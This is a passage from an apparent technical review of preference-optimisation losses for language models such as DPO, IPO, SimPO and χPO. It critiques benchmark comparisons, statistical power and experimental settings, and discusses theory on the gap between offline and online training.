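| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

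All scores are percentages. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for answer length, Arena-Hard uses a similar judge on 500 technical problems, and the last column is the average score on six mathematics tests.

The two derived methods, DPO and IPO, score close to the two heuristic ones, SimPO and ORPO. On Arena-Hard, the heuristic methods average 21.2 and the derived methods 19.1, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score. On mathematics, the derived methods are ahead by less than half a point.

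The larger gap is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down separately. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and on all four chat measures at 8B this division gave the largest gap of any, which would happen by chance one time in 70. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split with Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, but no clear split with Llama 3B or Qwen 7B. The split doesn't match the division between derived and heuristic losses, since NCA is in the weaker group even though its loss comes from noise-contrastive estimation, an established statistical method.

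To explain the gap, Gorbatovski and colleagues consider adding the same amount $c$ to the scores of both responses to a prompt. This doesn't change a pairwise loss, but it usually changes a pointwise one. Suppose ASFT gives the preferred response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is $\sigma(3)+\sigma(1)-1\approx0.68$, so training pushes both scores down together even though their order is already right. If a model tends to score every response to some prompts highly, a pointwise loss uses part of the network's capacity to remove that tendency, which doesn't improve the ranking. A common shift doesn't change DPO's loss, which makes likelihood displacement possible but may be an advantage here.

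They tested this explanation on tiny networks with artificial data, averaging results across 1,000 runs. When the data contained prompt-wide biases, pointwise losses did worse than pairwise losses in networks with three hidden units but matched them in networks with more than four. They also tried two ways of scoring responses that none of the original eight losses used. The pairwise version beat the pointwise one in all four comparisons, though by only 0.2 or 0.3 points at 7B.

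One of those two scores comes from repeating DPO's derivation with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, an equally principled starting point. The pairwise version averaged 28.4% on mathematics at 14B, 4.4 points below DPO and below all eight losses in the table, including the heuristic ones. Both losses follow from a stated objective, and the derivation gives no reason to expect this one to do so much worse.

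### Changing one component at a time

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how much the lack of a β had hurt ASFT. On a Reddit summarisation task, adding a β and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. After tuning, all eight losses had win rates between 87.2% and 92.6%. Testing only the published version of ASFT would have made the loss look far worse than the other seven.

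ASFT has no KL penalty for β to set, so β only controls how quickly the gradient shrinks on responses that the model already scores correctly. The best value in the summarisation task was 0.001, so the gradient barely shrank on those responses. β came from DPO's derivation, but the derivation doesn't explain why it helped ASFT.

Moving supervised training into its own stage, as the algebra of the odds score had suggested, also substantially improved ORPO. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues on one shared dataset, the change raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8 to 24.1 and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4.

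In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) broke about ten DPO variants into seven components and added these to DPO one by one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged the change across four AlpacaEval 2 win rates, one with and one without length correction from each of two judges.

| Component | Source of the idea | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
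| Length normalisation | heuristic, from ORPO and SimPO | +1.76 | – |
| Contextual scaling | a statistical model of rankings | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | DPO's maximum-likelihood argument | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Mixed reference model | a reinterpretation of SimPO's margin | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Fixed margin | classifiers | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss | IPO's derivation | −1.21 | – |
| Added supervised loss | heuristic | – | −2.26 |

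The standard error of a single win rate is between about 0.7 and 1.5 points, so several of these changes could be noise. Still, the largest gain came from dividing by length, which DPO's derivation does not support. Rejection sampling has the strongest theoretical justification of the changes listed, because if DPO estimates the optimal policy by maximum likelihood, the responses should come from that policy, and rejection sampling selects responses to approximate this. It made almost no difference to DPO and lowered the scores when combined with length normalisation.

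Theory was more useful in explaining the margin, which helps SimPO but hurts DPO. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SimPO's margin does the job of the missing reference model. A fixed margin is equivalent to a reference model that favours the preferred response by the same ratio in every pair. If so, a blend of this imaginary reference model and the real one might beat either of them. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap in average log-probability per token between the preferred and the rejected response, the blended loss is

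$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_{\pi}-\alpha\beta\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma\big)$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO, and $\alpha=1$ gives DPO with length normalisation. Values in between, which blend the two, did best in the sweep. But separately tuned SimPO came within about 0.1 points of the blend on the length-corrected score, so the practical gain over SimPO may be small.

The complete RainbowPO method, which combines length normalisation, the mixed reference model and contextual scaling, scored 51.7%, compared with 43.7% for a tuned DPO. Part of that lead is probably luck, because Zhao and colleagues selected components and settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2. The components also interact. Contextual scaling barely helped plain DPO, but removing it from the complete method lowered the score by 3.1 points. A derivation that correctly describes one component in isolation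 may therefore be of little use for predicting its effect in combination with others.

### How large a difference the studies could detect

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google compared seventeen algorithms, including several from reinforcement learning, in more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model (*RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, 2025). They report that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N consistently performed best. REINFORCE applies the policy gradient directly, and Best-of-N trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own responses.

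Their win rates against the starting model support most of this list. On summarisation, according to the larger of two judges, GRPO won 75% of comparisons, DPO, IPO and a version of REINFORCE each won 69%, and Best-of-N won 68%. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO and the same version of REINFORCE won 69% and GRPO won 68%, but IPO won only 51%. EXO, which was derived as a more exact way to reach the RLHF optimum, won 51% on summarisation and 48% on the other test. Derived losses were therefore among the best and the worst. But Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, which may account for some of its lead.

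The study's smaller differences are inconclusive. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 65% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The judge was also right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that truly won 75% of comparisons would appear to win 60%. The learning-rate search was probably too narrow as well. For summarisation with the learned reward model, at least twelve of the algorithms did best at the lowest rate listed, so even lower rates might have changed the order.

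Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried more systematically to separate real differences from luck. Li trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, using DPO and 19 of its variants with five random seeds each. Testing 19 variants against DPO at the usual threshold of $p<0.05$ would produce about one false positive, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss is a poor use of researchers' effort.

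But five seeds are too few to support that conclusion. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/5}\approx0.63s$. If $s$ were known exactly, an observed difference would have to exceed three standard errors, or $1.9s$, to pass the corrected threshold, and a true effect of about $2.4s$ would pass 80% of the time. Because $s$ must be estimated from the same few runs, the *t*-test requires a larger observed difference, about $2.7s$, and the true effect must be about $3.4s$ to pass 80% of the time. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, a loss would have to improve accuracy by nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of showing a significant gain.

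Li states that the design has 80% power to detect effects of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. An effect of that size would pass the corrected threshold only a few per cent of the time, and even the ordinary threshold only about 20% of the time.

ORPO scored 53.9%, a gain of 4.1 points over DPO (*p* = 0.013), but did not pass the corrected test. The gain was 2.5 standard deviations, which is very large by ordinary standards. To pass, ORPO would have needed a gain of about 6 points, because Li's version of the test allows for unequal spreads and ORPO's scores varied much less than DPO's. Without the correction, four variants differ from DPO at $p<0.05$, two better and two worse, where chance alone would produce about one. The typical variant differed from DPO by 2.4 points, more than the roughly one point that Li attributes to the loss. These results rule out very large improvements,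 but not smaller ones that most developers would want.

A software bug makes the spreads in accuracy across seeds doubtful. The PyTorch component that orders the training data uses seed 0 by default, and Li's code didn't pass it the seed for each run, so changing the seed didn't change the order. Twelve of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, yet Li reports a nonzero spread in accuracy for each of the twelve without explaining it.

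After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but DPO's standard deviation fell from 2.3 points to 0.6. If the smaller figure is closer to the truth, ORPO's gain would easily pass the test. The three retrained IPO models scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and the three DPO models between 48.2% and 49.6%. With so few runs, these results are only suggestive, but they would be hard to explain if the choice of loss made no difference.

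### The wrong scale for SimPO

SimPO's poor score, the one significant result, is probably due to its settings. Li says that each of the 20 variants ran with its published default settings, but lists β = 0.1 and a margin of γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. PyTorch's *SimPOLoss*, a ready-made implementation, uses 2.0 and 0.5. Li's margin is within the recommended range, but β is at least 20 times smaller than recommended. Li also used β = 0.1 for DPO, which sums log-probabilities over tokens, whereas SimPO averages them.

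SimPO's gradient weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The sigmoid falls to one half when $\Delta=\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.25 with the PyTorch settings and 5 with Li's. At a gap of 5, a typical token of the preferred response is about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

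When the model has already separated a pair by a gap of 1, the pair's weight with β = 2 has dropped from 0.62 at the start to 0.18, so other pairs have more influence on training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.60, so Li's SimPO keeps training almost equally on every pair, including those it has learned. A smaller β also shrinks the gradient, but the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels this by rescaling its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can degenerate without such a weight, so damage to SimPO would not be surprising.

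Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuning also suggests that much of SimPO's deficit in Li's comparison came from the choice of β rather than the loss. SimPO's best β was between 0.5 and 2 on their summarisation and chat tasks, but on mathematics with Qwen2.5, the setup closest to Li's, it was 20, the largest value they tried. With that β, SimPO still trailed DPO on GSM8K, but by 4.0 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B, compared with 11.5 points in Li's experiment. Those models are larger than Li's, so the results don't show how a properly scaled SimPO would do at 1.5B.

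### Rankings across model sizes

Li also compared eight algorithms at up to four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by the starting model and by the models trained from it with six of the algorithms.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
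| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, token-level version | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO ranks last among the offline methods at 1.5B and first at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to size, but several other things also differ at 7B. To save memory, Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. That may have limited the harm from SimPO's unusual β. Li checked for an effect of LoRA at 3B and found almost none. However, the 3B starting model failed mostly because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. It scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under marking that accepted other formats. The 3B check is therefore weak evidence about LoRA's effect on a 7B model that formats its answers well.

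Answer format also affects the scores at 7B. Under the more flexible marking, SimPO falls to 81.0% and DPO rises to 85.0%, putting DPO first and SimPO fourth of the five trained models. The reversal therefore seems to be mostly a change in how reliably each model writes the final answer in the expected format. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the bug, so each score in that column is effectively from a single run.

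Model size affects rankings in better-controlled work. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, all eight losses scored within about 1.1 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2 with a 3B model, but were up to 7.4 points apart with an 8B model. The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses was apparent only with the larger model.

The highest score at 1.5B came from an online method, a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token. It beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9, but took about six times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. At 0.5B it did slightly worse than DPO and took 46 times as long to train. Li attributes the better result at 1.5B to the larger model solving enough problems by itself to learn from its successes, which is one of several reasons online training might win. Online training did not always do well, since two other versions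 of GRPO reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B.

These differences disappeared on other tests. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the five trained 1.5B models that Li tested scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the models. Their averages on three tests of general reasoning also differed by less than half a point. Li's comparison is evidence about how well models learn one kind of school problem, and a loss that does best at this may not produce a better assistant.

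### The forecast about IPO

These studies also test Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' advance claim that IPO is better than DPO. The table includes SimPO and ORPO for comparison.

| Study and test | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B base, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
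| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 28.3 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 48.0 | 22.9 |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B, summarisation | 69 | 69 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B, helpfulness and harmlessness | 69 | 51 | – | – |
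| Li, Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K, five seeds | 49.8 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
| Li, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K, strict marking | 83.9 | 81.4 | 85.8 | – |

IPO beats DPO in two of the nine rows, ties in one and loses in six. The rows are not independent and some of the gaps are within the noise, but they show no sign that IPO is generally better. Avoiding DPO's overfitting does not seem to have consistently improved IPO's results in the settings tested.

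The heuristic losses are no more predictable. SimPO led DPO by 10 points when Zhao and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, but by under 5 points after further tuning and three passes. On the same test, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a lead of less than one point. ORPO ranges from the best of the four to the worst, depending partly on whether supervised training is a separate stage. Changing the training recipe can therefore shift a loss's score by more than the gap between most losses in a well-tuned comparison.

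### Sorting twenty variants by their derivation

Li lists 20 losses, which is enough to compare derived and heuristic methods as groups. Li did not group them this way. The rough grouping below is based on the loss formulas, the brief descriptions in the comparison studies and some general knowledge of the methods, not on a check of each original paper. Derived losses with heuristic parts count as derived, and heuristic losses that were given a derivation later count as heuristic.

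| Derived loss | Basis | GSM8K (%) | Heuristic loss | Main idea | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | a game between policies | 52.6 | ORPO | log odds as the score | 53.9 |
| IPO | a general preference objective | 52.4 | DPOP | a penalty if the preferred response loses probability | 53.6 |
| GPO | a general class of convex losses | 51.0 | Cal-DPO | fixed targets for the log-ratios | 52.2 |
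| RobustDPO | DPO with unreliable data | 50.9 | CPO | no reference model, plus a supervised loss | 51.4 |
| CDPO | DPO with some wrong labels | 50.7 | Hinge | a hinge in place of the logistic curve | 49.9 |
| KTO | prospect theory | 50.5 | ODPO | an offset added to DPO | 48.4 |
| DPO | the RLHF objective | 49.8 | APO | a separate push on each response | 48.1 |
| EXO | KL divergence from the RLHF optimum | 47.5 | FocalPO | new weights for easy and hard pairs | 47.0 |
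| R-DPO | the RLHF objective with a charge for length | 46.8 | BetaDPO | β varies during training | 45.8 |
| | | | AlphaPO | a reshaped version of SimPO's score | 41.7 |
| | | | SimPO | average log-probability and a margin | 38.2 |

The nine derived losses average 50.2% and the eleven heuristic ones average 48.2%. Excluding SimPO, whose β was unsuitable, raises the heuristic average to 49.2% and halves the gap to one point. If we treat the losses in each group as a random sample of their kind, that gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

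AlphaPO may have the same problem as SimPO. Its score is $\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(1-\pi(y\mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}\big)$, which approaches SimPO's as α approaches zero, and Li does not list a separate β for it. If both losses are excluded, the heuristic average is 50.0%, almost the same as the derived average.

Whether some methods count as derived or heuristic is debatable. Li describes R-DPO as having a robust divergence penalty, while Meng and colleagues describe it as having a length penalty, which follows from DPO's derivation if the reward itself penalizes length. Li labels ODPO as online DPO, while Zhao and colleagues use the name for DPO with an offset. With SimPO left out, counting R-DPO as heuristic widens the gap to 1.7 points, and counting ODPO as derived narrows it to 0.8.

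The groups differ more in spread than in average. The derived losses all score between 46.8% and 52.6%, while the heuristic losses have the two best scores and the three worst. The shared settings offer a simpler explanation for this than derivations protecting against very bad results, though they might do that too. Most of the derived losses keep DPO's log-ratio, so a β chosen for DPO is likely to suit them. A heuristic loss that scores responses on a different scale can fail because one setting needs adjusting, as ASFT did until Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned its β.

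## Theory and experiment on offline versus online training

Switching from offline to online training can affect results more than switching between well-tuned preference losses, which often makes little difference. DPO's derivation does not predict this. In the derivation, offline DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model share an optimum, so the same preference data should lead to equally good policies. In most direct comparisons, however, online training has produced better policies.

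### The same optimum by two routes

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the equivalence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Suppose one researcher fits a reward model to preference pairs and trains a policy against it, while another fits the policy to the same pairs directly. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-probabilities can, and both researchers optimise perfectly, they get the same policy however few pairs they have. This is because both are doing maximum likelihood, and the result doesn't depend on whether they write the scores as rewards or as probabilities. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can express the optimal policy.

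Information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Its labels for new responses are guesses based on those pairs.

Swamy and colleagues then compared offline and online training while changing as little else as possible. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline policy learned from human preference pairs with DPO. For the online policy, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the current policy, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked first and last. Both policies used the same loss, settings and number of training steps. The online policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried. Policies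 already trained with offline DPO also improved after a round of online training, without any new human judgements.

At least one assumption of the equivalence must therefore fail in a way that matters. Researchers have proposed several candidates.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the training data represent the responses that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the preference pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that some constant $C$ satisfies

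$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage.

A numerical example illustrates their argument. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each and never produces C. People like A and B equally. With $\beta=0.1$, suppose the trained policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01. The difference between them is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But each probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, which reduces it to 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference model never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy's value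 under the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

Online training would detect this, because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses and would sample C about once in ten tries. Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, which developers can enforce by clipping them. Moving away from the reference model can then raise the expected score by at most $2R$. The optimal policy does at least as well on the full objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. Local coverage is enough for policies within that bound.

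Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. The limit on scores also explains why their result is consistent with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved, which holds regardless of coverage. The equivalence assumes the same set of possible rewards for both methods, while the coverage proof limits the rewards only for RLHF. The two theorems lead to opposite expectations about online training, and only experiments can show which assumptions are closer to practice.

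Both coverage results are also worst-case guarantees. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so $C$ is finite in practice, but it is extremely large for long responses. The local constant can be very large too. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF optimum can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. A developer can't use a bound with such large constants to predict the size of the gap in a real training run.

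*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states that online methods need data that cover only the optimal policy, which is a stronger result than Song and colleagues prove. They conjecture that it is false for standard RLHF, because a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference model and still make some responses vastly more likely. The proof of the online advantage depends on the KL penalty and the limited scores rather than on exploration, to which the survey attributes it. Online methods do generate new responses, but a reward model trained on the old data labels them.

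Song and colleagues used their analysis to design HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the policy. These responses need no labels, so comparing HyPO with DPO isolates the effect of the penalty. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while the KL divergence fell by 40% and 29%, respectively. With three seeds each, the smaller model's gain is only about two standard errors, but the larger model's is clearer. HyPO still scored below published results for PPO on the same task, so the way offline methods apply the penalty probably explains some but not all of their deficit.

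### χPO and a stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep training offline and change the penalty. They start from the problem that a reward learned from the reference model's responses may be wrong about the policy's. If its typical error on the reference model's responses is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the policy's responses:

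$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\text{error}| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\Big] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}, \qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, $C^{\pi}$ is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two models. It averages the ratio of their probabilities, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio and so is much less sensitive to extreme ratios. Suppose a policy gives 1% probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples. That response adds 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to $C^{\pi}$.

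The rest of the derivation follows DPO's, except at one step. A pure χ² penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and then the reward can't be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues put the KL penalty back alongside the new one, which keeps every probability above zero. The resulting loss, χPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

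where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each response. DPO has $\log z$ in place of $\phi(z)$ and doesn't clip. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the χPO optimum makes no response more than 11 times as likely as before, while the DPO optimum can make one 22,000 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, χPO falls short of any chosen policy $\pi'$ by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. The data need to cover only $\pi'$. However, the proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded implicit rewards, and a network that can represent the optimal policy. This last assumption is the one that Gopalan and colleagues attacked in DPO. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that a developer can't observe.

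Their experiment on language models, which they call preliminary, used one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and the Reddit summaries. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
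| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerated long training and a weak penalty far better, as the theory had led Huang and colleagues to expect. But at the usual settings for DPO, in the first row, the two methods were level. The rows with $\beta=0.005$ also exaggerate the contrast, because the same $\beta$ gives χPO a stronger penalty. Near the reference model, $\phi$ rises twice as fast as the logarithm, so χPO behaves like DPO with twice the $\beta$, and the difference grows as the policy moves away. The experiment supports the guarantee against overtraining, but it gives no evidence that χPO beats a DPO run that stops in time.

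Experiments only partly support a warning from the same theory. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't generally protect against poor coverage, but the proof only establishes that this addition fails on some problem. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, it did stop safety-trained models from losing their refusals.

### Explanations that failed in 2024

Most of the early comparisons date from spring 2024, before Song and colleagues published their analysis, and used models that are now several generations old. They are still useful because they ruled out some explanations.

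In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that every policy PPO would find with perfect optimisation also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO would never find. One such policy gives 90% probability to a response that never appears in the data. When they trained small networks to choose among eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely. With language models, PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task they tried.

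PPO's success depended heavily on heuristics. Xu and colleagues found that it worked best with normalised advantages, large batches, and a reference model slowly updated as a moving average of the policy. The RLHF objective has a fixed reference model, so their theorem doesn't strictly describe the version of PPO that performed best. PPO also differs from DPO in its loss and its learned value estimates, and either could have contributed to the result.

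Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed this confusion by using the IPO loss for both kinds of training. They replaced the human judges with an 11-billion-parameter model so that they could measure the true preference exactly, and they compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training produced more improvement for a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though they tuned only the offline runs. Both kinds eventually got worse as the divergence grew.

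Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training works better because it uses more varied responses. If so, an offline run given the same responses should perform as well. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained a new policy on it offline. This closed little of the gap on three of the datasets but most of it on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena. Replaying the data in the original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the order of the responses must matter. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses need only be roughly up to date with the policy.

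This result counts against the idea that a more diverse dataset would make offline training as good as online training. It does not refute the coverage theorem, because DPO and IPO need data that cover every policy, and the shuffled data still cover only the responses from one run.

Using better responses didn't help offline training much either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with policies that had finished online training and won most of their comparisons, but offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. According to IPO's derivation, the trained model should have outperformed the policies that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the derivation fails here because it assumes data with full coverage.

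Another candidate explanation for the gap was accuracy at telling good responses from bad ones. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the training pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly and still wrote better responses. Among offline policies, accuracy barely correlated with win rate. The gap also persisted with larger networks and with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses.

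Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when online training is worthwhile. They varied how often the reference model produced the best responses, first in simple choice problems and then with language models. Fresh samples helped most when these responses were rare. When they were common, supervised training on a fixed dataset could be enough. The study also found a separate benefit from lowering the probability of bad responses, which DPO and PPO do but supervised training does not. These conditions could explain why some comparisons of online and offline training show a large gap and others almost none.

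### Checking answers and writing them

Swamy and colleagues re-examined these explanations in 2025, using DPO's loss instead of IPO's, and online training again performed better. To test whether extra samples simply make optimisation easier, they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, but the win rate barely changed. To test whether reward models benefit more from varied data, they repeated the comparison with pairs from a single policy, and a round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy.

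Swamy and colleagues did find that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy serving as its own reward model, when both started from the same network and used the same pairs. Adding DPO's reference model lowered accuracy further. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many responses. This differs from Tang and colleagues' finding about accuracy because the classifier here chooses among responses instead of writing them.

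Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model gets closer to the truth than a policy trained on the same pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. On this account, a reward model adds no information but makes better use of limited data. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size.

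The proposal implies that online training should lose its advantage when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing easier. Online training improved the offline policy's win rate by only about one point.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows a particular human-written one. Checking then requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline training brought a small one, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

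Both predictions held, but they could also follow from other theories. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers them better, and a smaller gap is also what the coverage theory predicts. The ROUGE-L test avoids this problem because the summaries keep their normal length. But a reward model without access to the human summary will probably be inaccurate, and training against an inaccurate reward model should fail under almost any theory. The hypothesis also implies that the gap will close with enough data. The gap stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues added data, which they explain by saying the dataset was far too small to show the effect.

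Full reinforcement learning has less consistent results than this one-round version of online DPO. The GRPO versions in Li's comparison had mixed scores.

### Deriving the right target

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) begin their derivation by setting two requirements for any measure of a model's quality. When the model and the opponent it is compared with each give one fixed response, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. When either one's responses vary, or the prompts vary, the measure must weight each case by how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate against a chosen opponent meets both requirements, provided that "win rate" includes averages of any increasing function of the preference probability.

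RLHF maximises a quantity of this kind when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO doesn't, because its loss can fall during likelihood displacement even as the responses get worse. Supervised training on preferred responses has a ceiling as well. Its best possible win rate over the original model is

$$\tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where $q$ is the chance that a response beats another from the same model, and the variance is taken over the model's own responses and averaged over prompts. If people agree on a strict ranking of a very large number of equally likely responses, the variance is 1/12 and the ceiling is two thirds, however much data there is. In theory, then, RLHF should do best, followed by DPO and then supervised training.

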